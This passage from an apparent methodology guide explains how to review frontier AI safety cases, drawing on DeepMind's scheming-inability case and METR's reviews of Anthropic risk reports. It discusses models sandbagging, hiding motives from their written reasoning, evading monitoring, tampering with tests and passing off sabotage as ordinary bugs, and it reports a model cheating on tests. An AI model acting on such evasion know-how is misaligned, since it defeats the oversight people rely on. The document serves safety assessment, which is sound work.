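### Listing the risk pathways

Once the reviewers have a model of the system, they can list risk pathways. As with the first read, each reviewer should start alone, and the team should finish its list before it sees the developer's, because it is hard to think of new pathways after reading someone else's. A pathway that appears only on the reviewers' list may be a gap in the case. If the developer listed pathways that the reviewers missed, the reviewers' list may be missing others too.

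The DeepMind reviewers couldn't keep entirely to this order. They had all read DeepMind's paper at the start, and it describes three threats: sabotage of code, of research and of decisions. They also say they brainstormed as a group, then examined four selected pathways more closely, although they recommend individual work first.

They divide the pathways into two kinds, each with two classes. Precursor pathways weaken a company's defences so that a later model can do harm. Harm-materialisation pathways lead directly to harm.

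| Kind | Class | Does the model need situational awareness and stealth? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precursor | A misaligned model deliberately weakens safeguards | Awareness probably; stealth generally not |
| Precursor | Staff rely on AI so much that they lose the understanding they need to oversee it | Neither |
| Harm-materialisation | A misaligned model causes the harm itself | Some of each, but less than DeepMind assumes, because the deployment can supply part of both |
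| Harm-materialisation | An employee unintentionally creates unsafe conditions, for example by granting too much access | Neither, though both would help |

The two classes that need neither ability are serious problems for the broad claim in DeepMind's diagram, because they could lead to harm even if all sixteen evaluations were perfect. But neither class requires a model to scheme, so DeepMind could avoid both problems by narrowing its claim to scheming.

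A model that deliberately weakened safeguards would still be a problem for the narrower claim. The reviewers argue that a model wouldn't need much stealth to do this because it could produce more work than people can reliably check. DeepMind assumes that oversight of the model would be at least as good as oversight of its staff. Who is right depends on how well Google's employees check AI-generated work, and neither paper measures this.

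The reviewers also rated the plausibility of these pathways: high for over-reliance without robust oversight, moderate for employee error, and low to moderate but rising for deliberate weakening of safeguards. These ratings are the judgements of a small team without inside knowledge of Google, and are more useful for deciding what to ask the company than for estimating risk. In one passage, the reviewers also mistakenly write that DeepMind requires situational awareness at "top-human level". DeepMind requires that level only for stealth, and basic situational awareness is enough.

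### Deciding how much rigour the case needs

The risk pathways helped the reviewers judge criticality, which depends on severity, exposure and controllability. For DeepMind's case, they rated severity at the highest level because the possible outcomes include attacks on national infrastructure. They considered exposure substantial even if only DeepMind's own staff use the model, and greater if all of Google does. They thought controllability was uncertain, since a scheming model would by definition try to hide its actions. Together, these judgements pointed to high criticality.

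Criticality has to reflect what would happen if the safety case were wrong, even though DeepMind might object that this assumes the model can scheme, which the case denies. Otherwise a developer could lower the standard of proof just by claiming that its system is harmless.

The reviewers compare their result with the categories used for cars and aircraft. ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in cars, has levels from A to D, with D the most demanding. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, has levels from A to E, but A is the most demanding. The reviewers say that a profile like the one they found would trigger the strictest requirements in either industry.

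It makes sense to ask about severity, exposure and controllability for AI too. The levels themselves transfer less well, because their main use is to set requirements for engineers. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical aircraft software, which it calls level A. Frontier AI has no such standard, so developers have to decide for themselves how much assurance is enough, as Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, an earlier paper with the same lead author as the DeepMind review. Calling a model "level A" would wrongly suggest that it had a precise set of requirements to meet.

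Numerical targets are also hard to carry over to AI. The DeepMind reviewers say that developers of systems capable of severe harm typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion, and that no known method can show this by testing a system only from the outside. To be 95% confident of a rate that low from tests alone, a developer would need about three billion independent trials without a failure. For an AI model, it isn't clear whether a trial should be a single prompt, a day's work or a whole deployment. The calculation also holds only if the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, and a scheming model might not.

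Reviewers can still use cars and aircraft to show how much work other industries put into dangerous systems. But reporting the three judgements separately, with reasons, is better than borrowing a letter rating from those industries. If DeepMind then showed, for example, that only a small, isolated team used the model, the reviewers could revise their judgement of exposure without revisiting severity.

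### Stating confidence

Decision-makers will want to know how confident they can be in the top-level claim. The DeepMind reviewers didn't try to answer this. They argue that assessing confidence is most useful once a case is logically sound and its defeaters have answers, and DeepMind's case had not reached that stage.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measurement can capture confidence in a case. They want assessors to look at the positive support for the case, the doubts that people have raised and investigated, and the residual doubts. They allow probabilities as a supplement, but only for cases that have already passed the logical checks.

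Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried two of Bloomfield and Rushby's methods on part of a safety case about cyber misuse. One method multiplies the confidence levels of the components together. The other adds up the doubts, so two components with 5% doubt each leave 10% doubt overall. With seven components, both methods required about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. With 95% confidence in each, multiplication would give only about 70% overall. A full safety case has many more than seven components, so almost any realistic case would end up with low overall confidence.

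In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, stopped recommending these two methods for general use. Both give lower and lower confidence further up the argument, largely regardless of how the argument works. The new approach depends on how the subclaims are related:

- If each subclaim builds on the one before, multiply the conditional probabilities. In the cyber case, a company had to detect a new kind of attack, revise its safety case and then take the system offline. With 48%, 81% and 56% confidence in these steps, the result is about 22%.
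- If the subclaims independently remove doubts about the same claim, multiply the doubts. Two lines of evidence with 5% and 10% doubt leave only 0.5%.
- If the subclaims cover different situations, such as separate hazards, take an average weighted by how much of the risk each one represents.
- If one subclaim covers everything that another does, use the stronger one alone. Nine copies of the same test would add nothing to the best of them.

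Confidence in a claim depends heavily on how the assessor combines confidence in its subclaims. Bloomfield and Rushby take three subclaims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%. Adding the doubts leaves 55% confidence in the claim, while treating the subclaims as independent support for it gives 99.7%. An assessor who reports either number without explaining how the subclaims relate to the claim leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it.

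Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. They also cite a review by Graydon and Holloway, which found that some of these methods give implausible results and that their inventors usually illustrate them with examples instead of testing whether they work. Bloomfield and Rushby show that their new method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, but this doesn't show that its numbers are accurate. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest having language models act as a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities. This could make the estimates easier to reproduce, but they could still be wrong.

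Words can also be misunderstood. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that different interpretations of the phrase "fair chance" contributed to the failure of the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. Before the Challenger disaster, by contrast, managers relied on far too optimistic numerical estimates, despite engineers' serious concerns about seals in cold weather. In *Certus*, Diemert and Weber (2025) propose a compromise in which assessors use ordinary words that stand for fuzzy sets. A value can belong partly to such a set, so 85% might count as mostly "high" and slightly "medium". They demonstrate the idea on one example from the car industry, so it is too early to say whether it improves decisions.

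For now, reviewers should probably state their confidence in each of a few important claims, using words with defined ranges, and say what would change it. A team reviewing DeepMind's case might report high confidence (above 90%) that the model can't reliably do the configuration-file tasks, but low confidence (below 60%) that it lacks the situational awareness it would need in deployment. The team might add that tests over several sessions with stored memory would do the most to change the second judgement.

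## Building the counter-case

By now the team has a long list of defeaters, some risk pathways and a judgement of the main evidence. A decision-maker can't tell from a list of twenty doubts which ones could change the conclusion. A counter-case is a structured argument by the reviewers that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports three counter-cases and takes the idea from *CAE Mini-Guide 7: Review and Challenge*, which Bloomfield, Chozos and Sketsiou wrote for users of the CAE notation.

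A counter-case is made of defeaters, some of which may be counter-examples, which are instances that show a general claim to be false. For the pill bottle, "the children in the trial may have been bored" is a defeater but not a counter-example, while "last year a four-year-old bit through one of these caps" is both. One counter-example is enough to refute a general claim, but only the claim as worded. If the manufacturer had claimed only that young children can't unscrew the cap, a child who bit through it would be irrelevant.

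"Counter-case" has a stronger meaning in some of the literature. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) defines it as an assurance case for the negation of the top claim. For the pill bottle, that would be an argument that a young child can get the pills. Reviewers like DeepMind's argue only that the manufacturer hasn't shown that a child can't get them. This is enough to reject a safety case, and it takes much less evidence. But a board would react very differently to "this system is dangerous" and "nobody has shown that this system is safe", so the reviewers have to state in the report which one they mean.

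### How to write one

1. Find the claims on which the conclusion depends. One way is to cross out each claim in turn and ask whether the conclusion still follows. If DeepMind's case loses the claim that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees, nothing is left to support the need for top human-level stealth.
2. Collect alternatives. The first-read list, the risk pathways and the judgements of the evidence will supply most of them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest another source, which is to turn the safety case around. Each doubt that the developer says it has dealt with becomes a possible claim in the counter-case, and each of the developer's claims becomes a place to look for defeaters.
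3. Choose a few. Barrett and colleagues brainstormed plausible alternatives and developed the three most promising. The best candidates would change the decision if they were right, and already have some evidence behind them.
4. Write each one as claims, arguments and evidence, with the same care that the team demanded of the developer.
5. State what would answer it.
6. Ask a colleague who didn't write it to try to refute it.

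For DeepMind's assumption about oversight, a short counter-case might look like this:

- Top-level claim: the safety case does not justify its claim that a misaligned model would need top human-level stealth to cause severe harm.
- Claim about dependence: this requirement holds only if Google oversees the model at least as well as it oversees its staff.
- Claim about support: the safety case does not show that Google does so.
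- Argument: if a claim depends on a premise that the case doesn't support, the case doesn't justify the claim.
- Evidence: DeepMind's paper does not say who reviews the model's work, who can block it or how quickly, and it warns that companies may oversee AI less strictly than people.
- What would answer it: a description of the oversight in the actual deployment, and a trial in which reviewers have to catch harmful changes that someone has planted.

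The last line makes the counter-case useful to the developer. It also helps the reviewers check their own objections, because a team that can't think of any possible answer may be objecting to something other than this safety case.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains how to record the investigation of a doubt and its outcome. It treats a doubt as a defeater that nobody has investigated yet. The investigator builds a small argument beneath the defeater, called a subcase. If the subcase holds up, the defeater stands until the developer fixes the flaw or accepts it as a residual doubt. If the defeater was a false alarm, someone refutes it, often by attaching a second defeater to a claim in its subcase. DeepMind could do this here by producing oversight records to challenge the claim about support. Replying that oversight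 is adequate would only restate the original claim.

### Reliance on evaluations

In the first counter-case, Barrett and colleagues argue that DeepMind's test results can't establish that the model lacks stealth and situational awareness. They give six sub-arguments joined by "or", so one sufficiently strong sub-argument is enough.

The logic behind this is simple. If a conclusion needs several premises, the developer has to justify all of them, and a critic has to undermine only one. With $J_1$ to $J_n$ standing for "premise 1 is justified" and so on,

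$$\neg (J_1 \wedge J_2 \wedge \dots \wedge J_n) \;\equiv\; \neg J_1 \vee \neg J_2 \vee \dots \vee \neg J_n.$$

Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to computer security, where the attacker needs one vulnerability and the defender has to protect against them all.

But this works only for premises that the conclusion depends on. DeepMind needs only one of the two abilities to be absent, so the stealth tests could still support the conclusion even if the awareness tests were worthless. Some of the six sub-arguments therefore can't defeat the whole case alone, even if they are correct.

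| Sub-argument | Tests it concerns | Could it defeat the whole case alone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model may have been sandbagging | Both sets | Yes |
| The awareness tests are too narrow | Awareness | No |
| The stealth tests provide less evidence than their number suggests | Stealth | No |
| Testing a model only from the outside can't give enough assurance | Both sets | Yes, if criticality is high |
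| The tests record what the model does, not what it is aware of | Awareness | No |
| The case has no argument that testing is a sufficient method | Both sets | Yes |

To rebut this counter-case, DeepMind would have to answer the three sub-arguments that concern both sets of tests, and either the one about stealth or the two about awareness. Its answers would need to be strong, because if each of the three shared sub-arguments still had a 10% chance of being right after DeepMind's reply, and they were independent, the chance that at least one was right would be $1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%$.

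Part of the objection to testing from the outside is that a model that later becomes stealthy enough will, by definition, defeat tests meant to detect stealth. DeepMind describes no way to notice when this has happened. The objection is strong, but it applies to any developer that relies on such tests, so it does little to show whether DeepMind's case is better or worse than another company's.

The reviewers also argue that a model might have situational awareness and choose not to act on it. This largely overlaps with another of their six sub-arguments, that the model might be sandbagging. The reviewers had criticised DeepMind for counting similar tests as separate evidence, and a developer could fairly make the same complaint here. The sub-argument does add a possible remedy, which is to use interpretability methods to examine the model's internals instead of relying on its behaviour.

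The objection about method is probably the easiest to confirm. When older industries claim that something can't go badly wrong, they support the claim with several kinds of evidence, such as tests, formal analysis, operating experience and independent assessment. DeepMind relies almost entirely on behavioural tests and doesn't argue that they are enough, which anyone can check by reading the paper.

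### Reliance on human oversight

The second counter-case is about the comparison between AI models and employees. Barrett and colleagues point out that the comparison needs three premises: that ordinary oversight has been enough to prevent severe harm by insiders, that companies will oversee AI at least as closely as people, and that AI is similar enough to people for the comparison to work. They challenge it on five grounds:

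- DeepMind doesn't describe the oversight in practical terms, such as who can approve an action or shut the model down.
- DeepMind asserts that oversight of people works, and there are historical cases in which it failed.
- AI differs from people in ways that matter for oversight. It works faster, it can produce more than anyone can check, and many copies of one model may fail in the same way.
- Companies have commercial reasons to oversee AI less closely, and people tend to check its work less as they come to trust it.
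- Human reviewers get tired, ignore frequent alarms and defer to machines.

They support the last ground with DeepMind's own results. In one of the stealth evaluations, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. The participants may have been rushed, but that matters less here than it did for stealth, because real reviewers are often short of time too. The result still doesn't show how well Google's reviewers would do.

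They add that a model may help write the monitors and logging systems that a company later uses to oversee AI. The oversight would then depend partly on the AI it is supposed to check.

This is the strongest of the three counter-cases because it concerns a premise that DeepMind's case needs but barely supports, and because several of its grounds develop doubts that DeepMind raised itself. DeepMind could also answer it by describing and testing its oversight.

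It doesn't quite defeat the whole case alone, however. Without the stealth requirement, DeepMind could still argue that severe harm requires situational awareness and that the model lacks it:

$$H \rightarrow A, \qquad \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H.$$

That argument is logically valid, but it depends entirely on the awareness tests, which the reviewers thought gave only weak support for a claim about deployment. The second counter-case is therefore strongest when combined with the criticism of those tests. Reviewers can easily miss this if they present each counter-case separately.

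### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

DeepMind's diagram contains the claim that people under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm". Barrett and colleagues offer two main counter-examples. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, somebody with access to an important system made a change without having to hide anything, and the ordinary controls failed to stop it.

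CrowdStrike probably meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, but Knight Capital's loss falls below their $1 billion threshold, so it isn't a counter-example unless they lower the threshold. The case still shows how little time people may have to react. The firm lost about $10 million a minute, and at that rate its loss would have passed $1 billion after roughly 98 minutes.

More seriously, both cases were accidents. If DeepMind narrowed its claim to "people under ordinary oversight can't *deliberately* cause severe harm unless they are extremely good at hiding it", neither would refute it.

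The reviewers could reply that if an honest mistake can get past the controls, so can a deliberate change that looks like one. This argument is reasonable, but it needs another premise about what the company does when the controls catch a harmful change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the controls catch 99% of harmful changes and that a misaligned model submits 100 of them. If the company treats each one it catches as an ordinary bug and lets the model continue, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$. If the company instead investigates the first one it catches and shuts the model down, a model that makes one attempt at a time has only about a 1% chance of ever succeeding, because it would almost always be caught on its first attempt.

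The accidents show that controls sometimes fail, and a model needs less stealth if it can make its failed attempts look innocent. That may be fairly easy for a coding assistant, because people expect it to write bugs. Neither DeepMind nor its reviewers measured how easy it is.

The reviewers briefly mention a third case, Société Générale, and group it with the other two as a failure of oversight that didn't involve top human-level covert behaviour. In 2008 the French bank announced a loss of about €4.9 billion from unauthorised trades by Jérôme Kerviel, who had hidden them with fictitious ones. The loss was well above the reviewers' threshold, and because the concealment was deliberate, the case bears more directly on scheming than either accident does. DeepMind could reply that Kerviel was unusually skilled at evading the bank's controls, which would fit its theory. The two sides would then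 have to say how much skill counts as "top human-level", a term DeepMind's case doesn't define.

Before using a historical example, a team should check whether the harm meets the review's definition, whether the person meant to cause or hide it, and whether the controls were comparable to those in the safety case.

### Reliance on product testing alone

In the third counter-case, Barrett and colleagues argue that tests of a product can't justify deploying a system capable of severe harm unless there is also evidence about the company and its processes. They give four ways a case based only on the product can fail.

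A counter-case can look for weaknesses in four areas, which are model changes, testing, governance and safety culture. Developers keep updating their models between major releases, and results for one version don't automatically hold for the next. A model with access to a company's code might be able to tamper with the software that runs the tests. Commercial pressure may lead a company to weaken its safeguards if nobody has the authority to refuse. Safety culture includes whether the people doing safety work are competent and whether staff can report problems without fear of blame.

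The point about versions is the best of these, because it is specific and easy to settle. DeepMind could state exactly which versions it tested and deployed, and repeat a few tests whenever the two differ. The points about governance and culture are harder to assess from outside, because a company may have good governance that it doesn't describe in a paper about testing.

One of the reviewers' supporting points is unfair. DeepMind's researchers wrote that their human baselines should be taken "with a pinch of salt" and that some thresholds were "somewhat arbitrary". The reviewers treat these as weaknesses that a process for ensuring competence would have caught, but the researchers had already caught and disclosed them. If reviewers use such admissions as evidence of poor competence, developers will have a reason to stop making them.

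### Can a hostile reviewer always find fault?

Barrett and colleagues follow Leveson's advice to try to show that the system is unsafe, and want reviewers to do their "best to break the safety case". Barrett, Fox and colleagues similarly want challengers inside and outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the developer's reasoning. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) proposes that developers themselves look for ways their system may be unsafe.

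A determined team that is told to find fault could write a counter-case against any safety case for a frontier model, because none is perfect. Suppose that such a team would produce a critical counter-case for 95% of bad safety cases and 90% of good ones. The likelihood ratio is then $0.95 / 0.90 \approx 1.06$, so a decision-maker has to learn from what the counter-case contains, since its existence is almost no evidence that the safety case is bad.

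Bloomfield and Rushby warn that too much conservatism leads developers to fill their safety cases with unnecessary evidence, and can even cause good systems to be rejected.

How hard reviewers should press a doubt depends partly on the system's criticality. A doubt that would be trivial for a system that sorts holiday photos may be a good reason to delay one that could disrupt power grids. The reviewers rated the criticality of DeepMind's case as high, which justifies pressing doubts they might otherwise drop, though it doesn't make a weak objection more likely to be true.

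It also helps if the team and the commissioner agree on a standard of proof before the review starts, so that the reviewers can't raise it each time the developer meets it. The standard has to be achievable. Barrett and colleagues want proof that the model wasn't sandbagging, and it isn't clear that anyone can supply it for a current frontier model. If no developer can meet a requirement, the reviewers should say so, because the decision is then whether to deploy any such model at all, and DeepMind's particular tests hardly matter.

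Finally, the developer should get to answer the counter-case before the team reaches a verdict. Some objections will rest on misunderstandings, and it is better to find these before a board reads them.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a separate team write the counter-case, because its different point of view may produce defeaters that nobody expected. But they caution that a completely independent team may build an argument so unlike the original that many of its defeaters are irrelevant. A team that follows the method above should have less trouble with this, because it has read the safety case closely.

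Psychologists have studied whether it helps to assign someone to disagree. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments compared having a devil's advocate criticise a plan with dialectical inquiry, in which people debate the plan against an opposing one based on different assumptions. It found clearer support for the devil's advocate. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), by Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, compared people who played the role with people who really held the minority view, and found that the real dissenters did more to stimulate original thinking in others. These experiments used small laboratory groups, none of which was reviewing a safety case, but the results suggest that the leader should assign each counter-case to somebody who raised the doubt in the first read and still believes it, rather than to whoever has time.

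Working with real critics can be uncomfortable for both sides. Barrett and colleagues recommend naming the company, rather than individual employees, as the author of a safety case that supports deployment. The company is responsible for the decision, and reviewers may find it easier to be blunt about a company's argument than about a colleague's.

### How to recognise a weak counter-case

Before the counter-case leaves the team, someone should read it as the developer would. These are the most common signs of trouble:

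- It would apply unchanged to every other safety case of the same type. Such an objection may be correct, but the report should label it as general.
- It refutes a claim that the developer could easily narrow. The accident at CrowdStrike is decisive against DeepMind's diagram and much less so against its text.
- It counts one doubt several times. Sandbagging appears in both the first and the third of the DeepMind counter-cases.
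- It moves from "any one of these is enough" to "together these are strong". Barrett and colleagues use both forms of words about the same six sub-arguments. If the sub-arguments are separately sufficient, the team should say which one it would defend if it had to drop the others. If they are strong only together, the team has to explain how they combine.
- It treats a possibility as evidence. "The model might have tampered with the tests" needs at least an account of what access the model had.
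- It hides its own steps. The DeepMind reviewers drew detailed diagrams for two of their counter-cases but left them out of the paper to save space, so DeepMind can't see exactly how each sub-argument supports the conclusion.

A counter-case with one of these faults may still be worth keeping, and the team can often repair it by cutting it down. For example, the objection to DeepMind's account of oversight can rest entirely on the fact that the safety case depends on a level of oversight that it doesn't describe. The team can leave out Knight Capital and the general remarks about tired reviewers.

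## Exchanges with the developer and the verdict

The developer should see the defeaters and the counter-cases while the review team can still change its mind. METR has had this exchange with Anthropic several times and published unusually detailed accounts. Each time, Anthropic had written a risk report, which works much like a safety case, arguing that some catastrophic risk from its Claude models was very low.

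### Ranking the defeaters

The leader should rank defeaters by their effect on the conclusion before sending them to the developer, because a developer that receives a long unranked list will probably answer the easy ones first. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) grades issues at three levels. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the key conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not change the key conclusion. A critical issue is likely to affect the key conclusion.

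These grades can mislead when reviewers believe a conclusion for reasons that aren't in the case. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), METR judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish the conclusion but recorded no critical issues. A reader who counted only critical issues would have thought the evidence was adequate. METR recorded none because it accepted the conclusion on outside evidence, which its objections didn't affect. It wrote that without that evidence it might have called some of the issues critical.

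It is better to grade each defeater against the case alone. The leader assumes that the defeater is right and asks whether the conclusion still stands without any outside evidence. For the pill bottle, "worn caps come off easily" would be critical, because most bottles at home have worn caps. A mistake in the age of one child in the trial would be minor. The team considers outside evidence later, when it decides on the verdict.

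The leader should also check how much depends on the claim being challenged. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), a doubt about Anthropic's tests for misaligned goals (its alignment assessment) weakened the argument on three of the eight risk pathways.

### What to do with the replies

For the May review, METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25, a draft of the review on April 14 and two finished versions on April 27. Sending the list first lets the developer correct factual errors before the reviewers build a long argument on them.

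The team should record each reply next to the original defeater, with the evidence that came with it and the team's decision. If the developer hasn't replied by the deadline, the defeater stays open with a note that there was no reply. These are some of the exchanges between METR and Anthropic:

| Doubt | Anthropic's reply | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training tasks might reward Opus 4.6 for seeking power | More detail on an automated scan of the tasks, which had failed on 4% of them, and on a human check of those | METR lowered the issue from significant to minor |
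| The report gave no score for a test of rare, deliberate failures | The score was low | METR closed the issue |
| Opus 4.6 was good at hiding side tasks in ordinary work | The experiments had flaws, and the model's real performance was probably worse | METR kept the issue as minor |
| Training might have taught Opus 4 to leave bad motives out of its written reasoning | At first, that such pressure was negligible; after a closer look, that it might not have been | METR kept the issue, and Anthropic revised parts of its report |

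The third reply made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments had flaws nobody had caught. Reviewers should consider both whether a reply answers the doubt and what it implies for the rest of the case.

The fourth doubt emerged because METR asked for the details behind an answer it could easily have accepted. A similar problem arose with a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five first gave answers suggesting it might. In March, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. By the May review, METR had learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The first answer was wrong in both cases, but there is no sign that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone.

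A team should therefore close a defeater only when it has evidence, not just an assurance. If the evidence is private, the report should make that clear. METR labels such issues "resolved by private correspondence", so readers know they can't check the answer themselves.

Correcting a report's wording resolves only objections about the wording. The survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the tools around the model, but Anthropic's report left out "modest". METR dropped its objection to the omission because it expected Anthropic to restore the word. That correction makes the report more accurate but doesn't make the survey better evidence.

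### Residual doubt and dissent

A defeater that is still unresolved after the exchange becomes a residual doubt only if the developer or the decision-maker assesses and accepts the risk. Reviewers judge whether that assessment is believable. They shouldn't accept the risk themselves, because they aren't accountable for the consequences.

In October 2025, METR thought Opus 4 might have learned to recognise tests without this ever appearing in its written reasoning, which would make the alignment assessment less reliable than Anthropic claimed. METR was less concerned about this because of experience with earlier models and because Opus 4 had very limited capabilities.

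That was a sensible reason to accept the doubt, but it would weaken as the models improved. By the March 2026 review of Opus 4.6, METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was partly about whether the model's recognition of tests had affected the alignment assessment. METR also had preliminary results suggesting that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring when its written reasoning was turned off. Anyone who accepts a remaining doubt should write down what the acceptance depends on. For Opus 4, this might have been "accepted while the model can't reliably do tasks that take a person an hour".

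Reviewers may also disagree with each other. Suppose five of the six think a case supports its conclusion and the sixth thinks its assumption about oversight is false. The leader should ask both sides what evidence would change their minds, and request it if it exists. If that doesn't settle it, the report should give the majority's verdict, quote the dissent in the dissenter's own words, and cite the defeater behind it by number. A compromise such as "the case mostly supports its conclusion" would hide the point the decision-maker most needs to examine.

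Developers have internal disagreements too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal documents and had it review a draft risk report. The model's review, which Anthropic published, described the decision to raise one risk rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Human reviewers can ask the developer who disagreed and why. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle over the risk report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports that it was breaking its own policy on sabotage risks.

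### Four verdicts

Once the exchange is over, the team needs to answer two questions separately. Would a reader who had only the case be right to accept its conclusion? And is the conclusion probably right, given everything else the reviewers know? With a further verdict for cases that nobody can assess, this gives four possibilities:

| Verdict | When to give it | What the decision-maker can do |
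| --- | --- | --- |
| The case supports its conclusion | The case is enough by itself, and someone has assessed the remaining doubts | Rely on it, within its scope and until it expires |
| The conclusion is probably right, but the case does not support it | The case falls short, but other evidence fills the gap | Rely on the other evidence for this system, and ask for a better case before the next one |
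| The conclusion is doubtful | The case falls short and nothing else fills the gap, or there is good evidence against the conclusion | Delay, restrict the deployment or ask for new evidence |
| The case cannot be reviewed as supplied | Something essential is missing | Treat the system as having no safety case |

METR doesn't use this scale, but its reviews of Anthropic's reports illustrate the first two verdicts.

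The October 2025 review comes closest to the first. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had concluded that the risk of misaligned actions by Anthropic's models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. METR read the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review and samples of test data, and could question staff in a shared Slack channel. It also asked Anthropic to fill in an "assurance checklist" of assumptions METR wanted to rely on. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability.

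METR took a good deal of what Anthropic told it on trust. It wanted to check those answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had done only one interview by the time it published. It also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, had grown between models.

METR agreed with the conclusion and thought the evidence as a whole was rigorous enough to support it. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory have bad motives that never appeared in its written reasoning. It also thought Anthropic hadn't explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed 3 and 9. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so METR and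 Anthropic had resolved more than the difference between the totals.

For its March 2026 review, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, read a draft internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. But it had to rely on Anthropic's private account of how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and of the scan for tasks that reward power-seeking. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible.

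But METR had two major disagreements. The first was about the alignment assessment, which had missed some misaligned behaviour that turned up elsewhere. For example, METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of its own tests, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though it hadn't checked the two models in the same way. The second was about Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on the model's abilities, which was the survey of 16 employees. METR recorded its view as "uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

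METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The review therefore falls somewhere between the first two verdicts, because METR did not call the evidence inadequate but drew part of its confidence from outside the case. A team in this position could decide by asking which verdict it would have given the day before the release.

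The May 2026 review is a clear example of the second verdict. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR received the survey questions, an internal review and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for faster progress in AI research. It saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations with the five employees, so it had to trust Anthropic's account of them.

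The survey was again the main evidence, and the lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50%". Sixteen such answers are compatible with a risk of 1% or 40%, so they can't show that the risk is very low. The survey's title and the label on its main table might also have nudged people towards saying the model was less capable.

METR's other objections were to Anthropic's argument, which treated AI research as an early warning for other fields without showing that automation would reach AI research first. The argument also considered only full automation. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

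METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated much of any dangerous field. This was reasonable evidence by May, but it wasn't available for the release decision in February. A team that gives the second verdict should date each piece of outside evidence, so that readers can see whether it existed when the developer decided.

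DeepMind's safety case illustrates the other two verdicts. It couldn't be reviewed as a case for deployment in the form supplied, because it didn't define severe harm or the system. After filling those gaps themselves, Barrett and colleagues judged the case inadequate and offered no other evidence for its conclusion, which fits the third verdict.

### Why METR published two versions

In March 2026 METR published two reviews of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, one of the version it received on February 11 and one of the revision it received on March 3. METR's second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) leaves out two significant issues and six minor ones that Anthropic's changes had resolved. METR again published two reviews in May, which differed by only one significant issue and one minor one.

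METR (2026) recommended the first of the March reviews to readers because it covers the report as METR originally received it, even though the second review describes the better document. METR (2026) gave the same advice in May.

One good reason is that the second review makes Anthropic's own work look better than it was, because Anthropic had fixed those problems with METR's help. The original review is therefore a better guide to the quality of the parts that nobody outside the company checked, and of the next report if nobody reviews it.

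In May there was also a practical reason, because METR based its updated review on changes it expected Anthropic to make, and Anthropic might have worded them differently or left them out. METR said it would publish a further review if the final text changed in a way that affected its opinions.

A decision-maker still needs the review of the current version, so it is best to publish both. Only one version of the October 2025 review came out, so readers can see that the number of issues fell but can't identify all the missing ones.

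### When a verdict expires

A verdict applies to one version of a case and to the facts at the time of the review. The May review covered Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, and METR noted that it did not apply to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic already had that model in April, so when the review came out, the review no longer covered the riskiest system the company was running.

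In August 2026 Anthropic changed two of its ratings. It raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

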